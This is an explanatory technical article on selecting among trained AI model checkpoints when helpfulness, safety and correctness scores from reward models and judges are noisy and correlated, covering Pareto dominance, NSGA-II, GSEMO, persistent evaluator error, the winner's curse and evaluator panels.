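# Selecting trained AI policies under noisy, correlated multi-objective reward signals

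## Background: scores, Pareto selection and kinds of noise

Training an AI model usually produces several versions of it, because developers save copies at intervals, known as checkpoints, and repeat runs with different settings. They then have to decide which versions to keep, release or train further. Each version is a *policy*, a trained model regarded as a rule that maps inputs to actions or answers. Choosing among policies draws on two older subjects: multi-objective optimisation, which deals with conflicting goals, and the theory of measurement error.

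Suppose a developer has twenty checkpoints of one language model and wants to keep three or four. The goals are helpfulness, safety and correctness, and each is an *objective*, a goal with its own column of scores. The developer runs every checkpoint on the same few hundred prompts, which produces too many answers to read, so three *reward models* score them. A reward model is a learned model that scores a policy's outputs in place of a person. Averaging over the prompts gives a table of twenty rows and three columns. These sixty numbers are only estimates of each checkpoint's *target quality*, which is how helpful, safe and correct careful people with unlimited time would find it. Some teams instead use a *judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The term *evaluator* covers both judges and reward models.

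Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. At each round of training, the team first used the reward scores to pick the best of several model variants, which saved money and time, and later had human raters evaluate the major versions. *PragReST* (2026) saved a checkpoint at every training step and chose among them using the same judge that had supplied the training reward, applied to new questions. If training has already rewarded a quirk of the judge, this kind of selection can reward it again.

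### Weighted sums and Pareto dominance

The quickest way to turn three columns into one ranking is a weighted sum. The developer picks weights $w_k$ that add up to one and ranks each checkpoint $x$ by

$$S_w(x)=\sum_k w_k\,y_k(x),$$

where $y_k(x)$ is the score of $x$ on objective $k$. Training on several goals often relies on the same formula. As Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, explain, its basic form needs a separate training run for every set of weights that somebody might want.

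The weights fix the trade-off before anyone has seen which trade-offs are possible. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that an engineer has to guess at weights, look at the resulting policy, adjust and try again, without ever seeing most of the alternatives. Choosing weights in advance also leaves a decision about values to whoever sets them. If safety scores span ten points and helpfulness scores span sixty, equal weights give helpfulness more influence, so a weighted sum needs a good method of normalisation, as *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) points out. Other formulas also fix the trade-off in advance. In training Llama 2, Meta's team used only the safety score when a prompt carried a risk tag or the safety score fell below 0.15,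 and only the helpfulness score otherwise.

Trying every possible weighting would still miss some candidates. Here are invented scores for six of the checkpoints, with correctness left out to keep the arithmetic short.

| Checkpoint | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 78 | 60 |
| C | 62 | 66 |
| D | 50 | 88 |
| E | 60 | 60 |
| F | 45 | 50 |

If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, D ranks first for $w$ below 0.5, B between 0.5 and 0.625, and A above that. C never ranks first, because it beats B only when $w$ is below about 0.27 and beats D only when $w$ is above about 0.65. Yet a developer who requires at least 61 on both goals must choose C. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the general rule that a winner under strictly positive weights is always an efficient trade-off, but that weights can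 reach all such trade-offs only if the attainable scores satisfy a convexity condition. The scores of twenty separate checkpoints are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

*Pareto dominance* needs no weights. Candidate $x$ dominates candidate $z$ if

$$y_k(x)\ge y_k(z)\ \text{for every objective } k,\quad\text{and}\quad y_k(x)>y_k(z)\ \text{for at least one.}$$

The first condition alone defines *weak* dominance, which also holds between candidates with identical scores. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the *Pareto set*, and their scores form the *Pareto front*. In the table, B and C both dominate E, and every checkpoint except A dominates F. The Pareto set is therefore A, B, C and D, and dominance does not rank C below the other three. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each objective, so stretching or shrinking one objective's scale does not change the Pareto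 set.

Pareto selection removes E and F, which are dominated, but leaves four checkpoints unranked. Somebody still has to choose among them, though they can now see the options. Adding objectives tends to leave more checkpoints to choose from, because a checkpoint cannot be dominated by another if it scores better on even one objective. Hayes and colleagues accept that single-objective methods are enough when people can state their preferences as a linear formula.

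### One generation of NSGA-II

Evolutionary algorithms use dominance to search for new candidates as well as to sort old ones. They maintain a population, make altered copies of its members and keep the better ones. The best-known one for several objectives is NSGA-II, the second version of the "nondominated sorting genetic algorithm", which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) presented in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. They designed it to find a range of trade-offs in one run, where older methods found one at a time. Its candidates can be bit strings, engineering designs or, in principle, neural network weights.

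Suppose the population has three members, A, D and E. A generation starts with tournaments, in each of which the algorithm draws two members at random and lets the better one reproduce. The better member is the one with the better dominance rank or, if the ranks are equal, fewer close neighbours. None of A, D and E dominates another, so their ranks are equal, and both A and D would beat E because they sit at the ends of the range. The next step is variation, in which crossover combines two winners and mutation makes small random changes. On a string of $n$ bits, mutation usually flips each bit with probability $1/n$; for policies, one might average the weights of two networks and perturb the result slightly. Suppose this produces B, C and F, which the evaluators then score.

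NSGA-II now merges the three parents with the three offspring, and all six compete on equal terms. Letting the best candidates found so far survive into the next round, whether they are parents or offspring, is called *elitism*.

Non-dominated sorting divides the merged pool into layers. The algorithm first counts how many others dominate each candidate, which gives zero for A, B, C and D, two for E and four for F. The candidates with a count of zero form the first front. The algorithm sets them aside and subtracts one from a candidate's count for each of them that dominated it, which leaves E with zero and F with one. E therefore forms the second front. Setting E aside takes F's count to zero, so F forms the third.

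The new population takes in whole fronts, best first, until one no longer fits. Here that happens at once, as the first front has four members and there are three places. To decide who gets in, NSGA-II computes the *crowding distance*, a measure of how far a candidate's scores lie from its neighbours' scores on the same front:

$$\mathrm{CD}(x)=\sum_{k}\frac{y_k(x_k^{+})-y_k(x_k^{-})}{y_k^{\max}-y_k^{\min}}.$$

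For each objective $k$, the algorithm sorts the front by score. $x_k^{+}$ and $x_k^{-}$ are the candidates just above and just below $x$ in that order, and the denominator is the range of scores on the front. The candidates at either end get an infinite distance. *Provable Speedups From Dynamic Population Sizes in Evolutionary Algorithms for Multiobjective Optimization* (Opris, 2026) adds a rule to avoid dividing by zero when all candidates on the front have the same score on an objective. The candidates between the two ends then get zero for that objective.

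A and D are kept because they hold the extremes. For B the sum is $(90-62)/40+(66-40)/48\approx1.24$, and for C it is $(78-50)/40+(88-60)/48\approx1.28$. Truncation keeps C, the more isolated of the two, and drops B, even though no candidate dominates B. The margin between them is small and depends only on their neighbours' scores. A developer who only wants to thin out a fixed list of checkpoints can use the sorting and truncation without the tournament and variation.

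### SEMO and GSEMO

Mathematical proofs about such algorithms often start with a simpler one. Laumanns, Thiele and colleagues (2002), in *Running time analysis of multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*, analysed SEMO, the "simple evolutionary multi-objective optimizer". SEMO starts with one random candidate. In each step, it picks a member of the population at random, mutates it and compares the offspring with every existing member. If any member dominates the offspring, SEMO discards the offspring. Otherwise, it adds the offspring and removes every existing member that the offspring weakly dominates.

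SEMO flips exactly one bit per mutation, so it can get stuck when no single flip helps. *Runtime Analysis of a Simple Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm* (Giel, 2005) studied the global variant, GSEMO, which flips each bit independently with probability $1/n$ and can in principle turn any string into any other in one mutation. Definitions of GSEMO differ slightly on ties. In Giel's outline, an offspring whose scores equal those of a population member is rejected, whereas in the version in *Tight Runtime Guarantees From Understanding the Population Dynamics of the GSEMO* (Doerr, Krejca and Opris, 2025), it replaces that member.

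If the six checkpoints arrive in the order A, D, E, B, C, F, the rule first keeps A, D and E, since none dominates another. It then adds B and removes E, which B dominates. Finally, it adds C and rejects F, leaving A, B, C and D. The population has no fixed size, and the rule does not use crowding distance. The population is an *archive*, a stored set of candidates that currently appear non-dominated.

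Losing E does no harm if the scores are exact. It might if they are inexact, because GSEMO removed E after a single comparison and keeps no reserve from which to restore it. NSGA-II, given five places instead of three, would have kept E behind the first front. *Analysing the Robustness of NSGA-II under Noise* (Dang, Opris and colleagues, 2023) bases its comparison of the two algorithms on this difference.

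### Fresh noise and persistent error

So far the scores have passed for the truth. Write $f_k(x)$ for the target quality of candidate $x$ on objective $k$. What the developer has is a reading,

$$y_k(x)=f_k(x)+e_k(x),$$

with an error $e_k(x)$ that nobody observes. Dominance between readings is then only apparent dominance; true dominance compares the values of $f$.

The usual textbook model, which Jin and Branke's survey *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (2005) adopts, treats the error as random with mean zero and often as normally distributed. Each evaluation draws a new error, hence the name *fresh noise*. *Resampling* means evaluating the same candidate again and combining the readings. Averaging $R$ independent readings divides the standard deviation of the error by $\sqrt{R}$.

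*Noisy Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms* (Rakshit, Konar and Das, 2016) describes how noise can cause selection to reject a good candidate whose score is too low or keep a poor one whose score is too high. Suppose two checkpoints have a true helpfulness of 70 and 66, but score 69 and 73 when each is measured once. The developer picks the second. Its score exceeds its true helpfulness by 7 points, which is the *overstatement*. Its true helpfulness is 4 points lower than that of the rejected checkpoint, which is the *regret*.

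Jin and Branke distinguish noise from the error of a fitted model, which people optimise when the true measure takes too many resources to evaluate or does not exist as a formula. This error is fixed once the model is fitted, so evaluating the same design again gives the same error. One of their examples is a model that stands in for a human evaluator who tires of rating designs, which is close to a reward model. Researchers have studied evolutionary search under noise since at least the late 1980s, often with faulty sensors or randomised simulations in mind. Learned reward models later posed a similar problem for language models, with the fitted model's own error added to random noise.

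An evaluator $j$ therefore contributes two terms. Its reading number $r$ of candidate $x$ is

$$y_{k,j,r}(x)=f_k(x)+b_{k,j}(x)+\varepsilon_{k,j,r}(x),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and $b$ is *persistent error*, which the evaluator repeats each time it scores the same candidate. The mean squared error of an average of $R$ readings is $b^2+\sigma^2/R$. With $b=3$ and $\sigma=6$, one reading is typically off by 6.7 points and thirty-six readings by 3.2. No number of readings brings the figure below 3.

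Persistent error is harmless if it is the same for every candidate. A strict judge that takes five points off everyone doesn't change any comparison, and Dang and colleagues note that adding a constant to every value of an objective doesn't change how NSGA-II and GSEMO behave. Persistent error does damage when it varies between candidates, as when a judge has a bias toward long answers and one checkpoint is wordier than another. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same point about comparing old and new versions of a product. A judge that is equally accurate on both versions only rescales the measured difference. If its accuracy depends on the version, the measured difference can have the wrong sign, and more test tasks then make the wrong figure more precise.

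Whether an error counts as fresh depends on what the developer redraws. LLM judges add fresh noise of their own because they sample their output at random, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) notes that the same judge can give different scores to the same answer. A typical reward model computes one fixed number from a given text, so the fresh noise in its scores comes from the checkpoint's answers and the choice of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into a part due to the draw of questions and a part due to the draw of answers. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns, rerunning a judge with one fixed instruction holds the wording of that instruction constant. Any error caused by the wording therefore looks persistent until somebody rephrases the instruction. Errors due to the choice of prompts also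 recur on every rerun that uses the same prompts, which is why *Scoring What Matters* (2026) chose checkpoints on 64 prompts and tested the choice on 64 others.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put several of these sources into one formula. Let a policy answer $n$ prompts $m$ times each, and let $K$ judges from a pool of $K_{\text{tot}}$ score every answer. The variance of the average score is

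$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{nm}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nmK}+\frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}.$$

The four terms represent the prompts, the answers, a residual and the differences between judges. The judge term contains neither $n$ nor $m$, so it shrinks only when judges are added, not prompts or answers. It reaches zero when the whole pool takes part, but Zhu and colleagues measure each judge against the pool's average, so the term doesn't capture mistakes that all the judges make.

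Storing scores can also make fresh noise persist. Doerr and colleagues assume that an algorithm evaluates each candidate only once, on creation. If the evaluation is noisy, a candidate with a lucky score keeps it for as long as the candidate survives. Dang and colleagues redraw the noise every generation, so a candidate keeps a lucky score only until the next one.

### Three different correlations

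With several objectives and several evaluators, the word "correlated" can refer to three quite different things.

One kind of correlation is between the *true values of two objectives* across candidates. For example, cars with powerful engines tend to burn more fuel, and better instruments would not change that. Among checkpoints, extra training in caution may raise true safety and lower true helpfulness. In symbols, this is the correlation of $f_1(x)$ with $f_2(x)$ across candidates $x$, and it governs which trade-offs exist.

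The *errors on two objectives for one candidate*, $e_1(x)$ and $e_2(x)$, can be correlated even when the true values are not. A pupil who sits a maths paper and a history paper with a fever will probably get too low a mark in both, even if talent for one subject is unrelated to talent for the other. The reward model in *Pragma-VL* (2026) could produce such a correlation because its separate outputs for helpfulness and safety share one network, and an error in that network could push both scores the same way. Dang and colleagues study an extreme form, in which each evaluation has a fixed probability of adding the same amount to all objectives and otherwise adds nothing.

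The errors of two evaluators of the same goal can also be correlated, and the part those errors have in common is called *shared error*. For example, if two teachers mark the same essay and both mistake neat handwriting for good argument, both marks will be too high, and the second will seem to confirm the first. Similarly, two reward models trained on the same human comparisons may both have learned to prefer long answers, and averaging their scores would keep that preference. Averaging evaluators of one goal is meant to improve the estimate of a single quantity, whereas averaging helpfulness with safety trades one goal against another and reintroduces the weights that Pareto dominance avoids.

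A table of scores does not show which correlation is at work. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_1,y_2)=\operatorname{Cov}(f_1,f_2)+\operatorname{Cov}(e_1,e_2).$$

If the true covariance is −20 and the error covariance is +20, the scores look uncorrelated even though the goals conflict. Schultzberg applies the same decomposition to a product change's effect on an offline test and its effect on users. He subtracts the covariance matrix of the errors from that of the measurements to recover the covariance matrix of the true effects.

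The subtraction requires knowing the error term. For fresh noise, we can estimate it by scoring the same candidate repeatedly and measuring how much the scores vary. Persistent error doesn't vary between readings, so the calculation counts it as part of the true values. Similarly, two evaluators that agree on every checkpoint may both be right or both be wrong in the same way. We can only tell which by checking them against an outside reference, such as careful human ratings or questions with known answers.

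## Calculations: what noise and correlation do to ranking, diversity and elitism

A developer who knows the size of the errors can calculate how often Pareto selection will go wrong. Any figure below without a named source is an original calculation from the assumptions stated beside it.

### Three misreadings

Suppose five checkpoints, unrelated to the six used earlier, have these true scores for helpfulness and safety on a ten-point scale: A (8, 2), B (6, 5), C (5, 4), D (2, 8) and E (7, 1). B dominates C, and A dominates E, so the true Pareto set is A, B and D. The table shows what happens when an evaluator scores one checkpoint incorrectly and the other four correctly.

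| Misreading | Error | Apparent Pareto set |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | A, B, D |
| C as (7, 6) | +2 on both objectives | A, C, D |
| C as (7, 4) | +2 on helpfulness | A, B, C, D |
| E as (9, 1) | +2 on helpfulness | A, B, D, E |

If C is read as (7, 6), it appears to dominate B and removes it, permanently in an archive like GSEMO's. A reading of (7, 4) does less harm. B still has the better safety score, so neither appears to dominate the other and C joins the front. The developer then has four options instead of three, one of which is actually worse than another on both goals. If NSGA-II has only three places, truncation happens to correct the mistake by dropping C, because its crowding distance is 0.83 and B's is 1.5.

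E, at (9, 1), has the highest helpfulness reading, so it becomes an extreme point of the front and gets an infinite crowding distance. A was the extreme point at that end but is now an interior point, with a distance of $3/7+4/7=1$ compared with about 1.71 for B. With three places, NSGA-II keeps E, D and B and drops A, although A is truly better than E on both objectives. The highest reading on an objective always gets an infinite distance, and a high reading is more likely than others to contain a large positive error, so a rule meant to preserve diversity also protects policies at the ends of the front whose readings are inflated by noise.

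Elitism then keeps lucky candidates in the population. Suppose the algorithm stores each score and never evaluates a candidate twice. E stays on the front until a rival has readings at least as high on both objectives, including at least 9 for helpfulness. None of the five has a true helpfulness of 9, so only another lucky reading could remove E. A good candidate with an unluckily low reading, however, leaves the population and is not evaluated again, so overestimates accumulate. Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn (2025), in *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems*, describe the same weakness in NSGA-II. They note that without resampling, overestimated points may stay on the front permanently and keep influencing which candidates reproduce.

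### The chance of a wrong verdict

When we compare two candidates $x$ and $z$, either $x$ appears to dominate, $z$ appears to dominate, or the two look incomparable. To find the probability of each outcome, we assume that every reading has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of two objectives. Errors on different candidates are independent, but the two errors on the same candidate have correlation $r$. *Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling* (Kone, Jourdan and Kaufmann, 2024) also models readings as normal vectors with correlated components, and gives the example of clinical trials that measure both toxicity and efficacy.

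Let $D_k=y_k(x)-y_k(z)$ be the difference between the readings on objective $k$. Its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt2$ because it contains two independent errors. The correlation between $D_1$ and $D_2$ is still $r$. Candidate $x$ appears to dominate when both differences are positive.

If the two candidates are truly equal, both differences have mean zero. The chance that two such normal variables are both positive is a classical result, usually called Sheppard's theorem, although *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) credits Stieltjes with an earlier version:

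$$P(D_1>0,\;D_2>0)=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi}.$$

By symmetry, $z$ has the same chance of appearing to dominate $x$. Adding the two gives

$$P(\text{one appears to dominate})=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The probability that one of two equally good candidates appears to beat the other on both objectives is one half when the errors are independent, two thirds when their correlation $r$ is 0.5, and one when $r=1$. It falls to one third at $r=-0.5$. Every such win is false because the candidates are equal. A developer who sees one checkpoint beat another on both helpfulness and safety may take the second win as confirmation of the first, but if $r$ is close to 1, both wins come from the same random error.

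False dominance becomes rarer with more objectives if the errors are independent. With $m$ objectives, each of two equal candidates wins every comparison with probability $2^{-m}$, so one of them appears to dominate with probability $2^{1-m}$, which is 25% for three objectives, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) derives the same expression for any two random solutions with independent objective values. Positive correlation between the errors makes false dominance more likely. For three objectives with equal correlations $r$, the probability is $1/4+3\arcsin(r)/2\pi$, by the three-variable version of Sheppard's theorem in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*. At $r=0.5$ this is one half, the same as for two independent objectives.

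Most pairs are not exactly equal. In the example, B is better than C by one point on each objective. If the noise standard deviation $\sigma$ is also one point, B has the higher reading on a given objective with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)\approx0.76$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With independent errors, B appears to dominate with probability $0.76^2$, or about 58%, and C appears to dominate with probability $0.24^2$, or about 6%. In the remaining 36% of cases, they look incomparable. Averaging four readings halves the noise and raises B's probability of having the higher reading on a given objective from 0.76 to $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)\approx0.92$.

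| Readings per candidate | Error correlation $r$ | Right verdict | Reversal | Apparent incomparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 63% | 11% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 24% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 85% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| 4 | 1 | 92% | 8% | 0 |

Correlation raises the chance of a right verdict and the chance of a reversal by the same amount. With one reading, the difference between the two is 52 percentage points in every row, because it equals $P(D_1>0)+P(D_2>0)-1$, which does not depend on $r$. Correlated errors therefore make one candidate appear to dominate more often, but the verdict is less reliable when this happens. It is right 91% of the time at $r=0$ and 76% of the time at $r=1$.

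The effect has the same direction for any gap. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) uses Slepian's inequality to compare normal vectors. The inequality shows that raising the correlations while holding the variances fixed raises the probability that all components lie above their thresholds. It applies to both right verdicts and reversals, for any number of objectives.

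Two policies that represent a real trade-off should be judged incomparable. Suppose $x$ is better than the other policy by $\sigma$ on helpfulness and worse by $\sigma$ on safety. With one reading and independent errors, one policy falsely appears to dominate the other 36% of the time. This rises to 45% when the errors are correlated at $r=0.5$ and 48% at $r=1$. Four readings with independent errors reduce it to 14%. False dominance does more harm here than false incomparability did for B and C, because it deletes a legitimate option, whereas false incomparability leaves an inferior one in the set for later inspection.

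We can use the same numbers to work out what fresh evaluations could do for an elitist algorithm. Suppose it re-evaluates both A and E in every generation, with independent errors, and drops one as soon as the other appears to dominate it. A is one point better on both objectives, so with $\sigma=1$, A appears to dominate E 58% of the time and E appears to dominate A 6% of the time. Otherwise the algorithm keeps both and evaluates them again. A eventually displaces E with probability $0.58/(0.58+0.06)$, about 91%. If the algorithm stores the first readings instead, the pair has a 36% chance of looking incomparable and staying that way. With $r=1$, re-evaluation doesn't help with this pair, because one always appears to dominate the other in the first comparison, and 24% of the time it is the wrong one.

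### How many candidates appear non-dominated

When noise is much larger than the differences in quality, the readings are close to random numbers, so we can learn little about the candidates from the size of the apparent Pareto front.

With two objectives whose readings are independent, the expected front size for $n$ candidates is $1+1/2+\dots+1/n$, which is about 5 for 100 candidates. If we rank the candidates by their helpfulness readings, best first, only the $i-1$ candidates above place $i$ can dominate the one in that place. That candidate is therefore on the front if it has the best safety reading among the top $i$, which happens with probability $1/i$. Adding these probabilities over all $n$ places gives the expected size.

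For three objectives, the candidate in place $i$ must be non-dominated among the top $i$ on the two remaining objectives, and the argument repeats. Xiao and Li (2020), in *Sampling-Based Approximate Skyline Calculation on Big Data*, give the general recursion. ("Skyline" is the database term for a Pareto set.) With $H_{0,n}=1$ and

$$H_{d,n}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{H_{d-1,i}}{i},$$

the expected front size for $d$ objectives is $H_{d-1,n}$. It requires independent objectives and no ties, but the shape of the distributions doesn't matter. The recursion gives these values, rounded to whole candidates:

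| Candidates | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 4 objectives | 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| 100 | 5 | 14 | 28 | 44 |

Suppose one of twenty checkpoints is the best on helpfulness, safety and correctness, but only by tiny margins. The true Pareto set has one member, but the one computed from noisy scores has about seven, and the best checkpoint has only slightly more than a 7-in-20 chance of being among them. A developer who interprets the seven as different trade-offs would be mistaking noise for real differences between checkpoints.

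Experiments agree with the recursion at small sizes. In random populations of ten, Allmendinger and colleagues found about 30% of solutions non-dominated on two objectives and about 50% on three; the recursion gives 29% and 51%. For large $n$, Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, quote the approximation $(\log n)^{d-1}/(d-1)!$ for the expected number of non-dominated candidates. It converges slowly: for 100 candidates and three objectives it gives 10.6, while the exact answer is 14.3. They also show that dominance stops removing candidates at about $2.9\log n$ objectives, where one dominated candidate is left on average. That is about nine objectives for twenty candidates and thirteen for a hundred. A developer who splits safety into many separately scored objectives could reach nine quite easily.

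These counts assume that errors are independent across objectives. If the errors are perfectly correlated and much larger than the differences in quality between candidates, one candidate will appear to dominate all the others by luck and be the only member of the front, so a small front is not evidence of accurate scoring.

The size of the *real* front depends on how the objectives' true values are related. *Aggregate Skyline Join Queries* gives the two limits.

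In this 2012 study of database queries, one record dominates all the rest if the objectives are perfectly correlated, and every record is non-dominated if they are perfectly anti-correlated.

Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, measured how the share of solutions that are Pareto-optimal changes with the correlation between objectives. They built artificial problems on 18-bit strings with adjustable correlation and checked all 262,144 strings in each. With two objectives, the Pareto-optimal share fell from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 as the correlation rose from strongly negative to strongly positive. With five objectives, it fell from about 1 in 10 at a correlation of −0.2 to 1 in 100,000 near 1. They could not go far below −0.2 with five objectives, because two objectives that both conflict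 with a third tend to move together. Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026), in *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization*, enumerated 3,300 similar problems with two to four objectives and also found that the Pareto front shrinks as correlation rises and grows as objectives are added.

Verel and colleagues also found that at a correlation of 0.9, nearly every Pareto-optimal solution is optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives. So a developer loses little by combining helpfulness and correctness into a weighted sum if the two rise together across checkpoints.

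Noise can shrink the apparent Pareto front as well as inflate it. Suppose a hundred checkpoints lie on a perfect trade-off, so that all of them belong to the Pareto set. If independent noise is much larger than the differences between them, only about five appear non-dominated, and the other 95 wrongly appear inferior. Heavy independent noise pulls the apparent front towards the size expected of random numbers, whatever the size of the real one.

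### The selected maximum

Choosing the highest reading favours positive errors, even if each reading is unbiased. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces it to Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least the maximum of their expected values.

When $N$ equally good candidates have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's score exceeds its true value by $\sigma\kappa_N$ on average, where $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal variables. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives $\kappa_4\approx1.03$ and $\kappa_{16}\approx1.77$. For twenty candidates $\kappa_N$ is 1.87, and for a hundred it is 2.51. The common approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is too high at these sizes, giving 1.67 instead of 1.03 for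 four candidates. With twenty equally good checkpoints and an error standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's score is on average 5.6 points too high, but the regret is zero because every checkpoint is equally good.

If the candidates differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let their true qualities be normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. On average, the winner's reading exceeds the mean of the group by $\kappa_N\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, and the real share of that lead is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. The rest is overstatement:

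$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\,\kappa_N.$$

With twenty checkpoints and $s=\sigma=3$, the winner appears to be 7.9 points above the mean but is really 4.0 points above. The truly best checkpoint is on average 5.6 points above the mean, so the regret is 1.6 points. Averaging four independent readings of each checkpoint cuts the overstatement from 4.0 to 1.3 points and the regret to 0.6.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled the test tasks and re-ranked the models to estimate how much public leaderboards overstate the leading models' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two models tied for first among 173 scored 79.2%, which the method lowers by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than this correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to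 3.86 points. To check the method, they ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

Under Pareto selection, the same winner's curse affects each objective separately. With three objectives and twenty equally good checkpoints, the highest reading on each objective is on average $1.87\sigma$ too high, and NSGA-II gives the checkpoints with those readings an infinite crowding distance.

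An elitist rule adds another filter, because a new candidate enters only if it appears better than what it replaces. Hu and Tang work out a simple case in which a change makes a system worse by one noise standard deviation. The measured effect is unbiased over all trials, but in trials where the change appears to help, the measurement overstates the effect by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. They also tested loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the surviving instruction's score on the fixed set exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13.6 points when the fixed set had 16 questions, 7.2 points with 64 and 1.7 points with 256, after allowing for the same gap in the starting instruction.

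The incumbent's luck also affects later comparisons, because a challenger has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in". It might block real improvements, but it also blocks some harmful changes, and most of the rewrites after the first round were harmful. Drawing new questions in every round removes the stored luck, but it did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

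### What averaging leaves behind

The calculations so far assume that errors are redrawn at each reading. If persistent errors vary between candidates with standard deviation $\tau$, rereading cannot reduce the error variance below $\tau^2$. After $R$ readings by one evaluator, the earlier results still hold with $\tau^2+\sigma^2/R$ in place of the noise variance. For two candidates whose true gap is $\tau$ on both objectives, with independent errors across objectives, even unlimited readings give the right verdict only 58% of the time and a reversal 6% of the time, the same as a single reading with fresh noise of standard deviation $\tau$. With twenty checkpoints and $s=\tau=3$, the top score after unlimited readings still overstates the selected checkpoint's true value by 4.0 points, and the regret is 1.6.

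Adding evaluators of the same goal can lower the floor if they make different mistakes. Let $J$ evaluators have errors of equal variance $v$, and let $r_{\text{ev}}$ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. This is a correlation between evaluators of one goal, whereas $r$ above was between objectives. The sum of the errors has $J$ variance terms and $J(J-1)$ covariance terms, so the variance of their average is

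$$\frac{Jv+J(J-1)r_{\text{ev}}v}{J^2}=\frac{v}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)r_{\text{ev}}}.$$

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use this formula for panels of judges and reward models. $J_{\text{eff}}$, the *effective number of evaluators*, is the number of independent evaluators whose average would be as precise as the panel's. At a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.82. As the panel grows, $J_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/r_{\text{ev}}$, so no panel with that correlation is equivalent to more than two independent evaluators.

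Splitting the error into its sources shows which expense reduces which part. If each of $J$ evaluators reads every candidate $R$ times, with independent fresh noise, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$V_{\text{shared}}+\frac{V_{\text{own}}}{J}+\frac{V_{\text{fresh}}}{JR},$$

where $V_{\text{shared}}$ comes from persistent errors that all the evaluators make and $V_{\text{own}}$ from those peculiar to each. Rereading reduces only the last term, while new evaluators reduce the last two. Rereading also raises the correlation between evaluators, since it removes noise that they did not share. If the three variances are 1, 1 and 2, the correlation between single readings is 0.25 and five evaluators count as 2.5. After unlimited rereading, the correlation is 0.5 and they count as 1.67. The panel has still become more accurate, with its error variance down from 1.6 to 1.2. An effective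 number therefore compares a panel with one of its own members, and a developer should not use it alone to compare two panels.

For B and C, with a gap of one error standard deviation on both objectives, four independent readings gave the right verdict 85% of the time. Four evaluators per objective with $r_{\text{ev}}=0.5$, and independent errors across objectives, give the right verdict only 66% of the time and reverse it 3% of the time. An unlimited number of such evaluators would be right 71% of the time. The longer the list of candidates, the more the remaining error can inflate the selected candidate's score. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on this overstatement that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length.

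## Proofs about evolutionary algorithms under noise

The calculations above deal with single comparisons. An evolutionary algorithm makes thousands of comparisons in a row, and each result affects which candidates can reproduce later. *Runtime analysis* is the mathematical study of how long such a search takes. Researchers choose a problem whose Pareto front they know and bound the expected number of evaluations until the population covers the front. A population covers the front when it contains a candidate for every point on the front. Doerr and colleagues stop counting the first time this happens, even if the algorithm would later lose part of the front.

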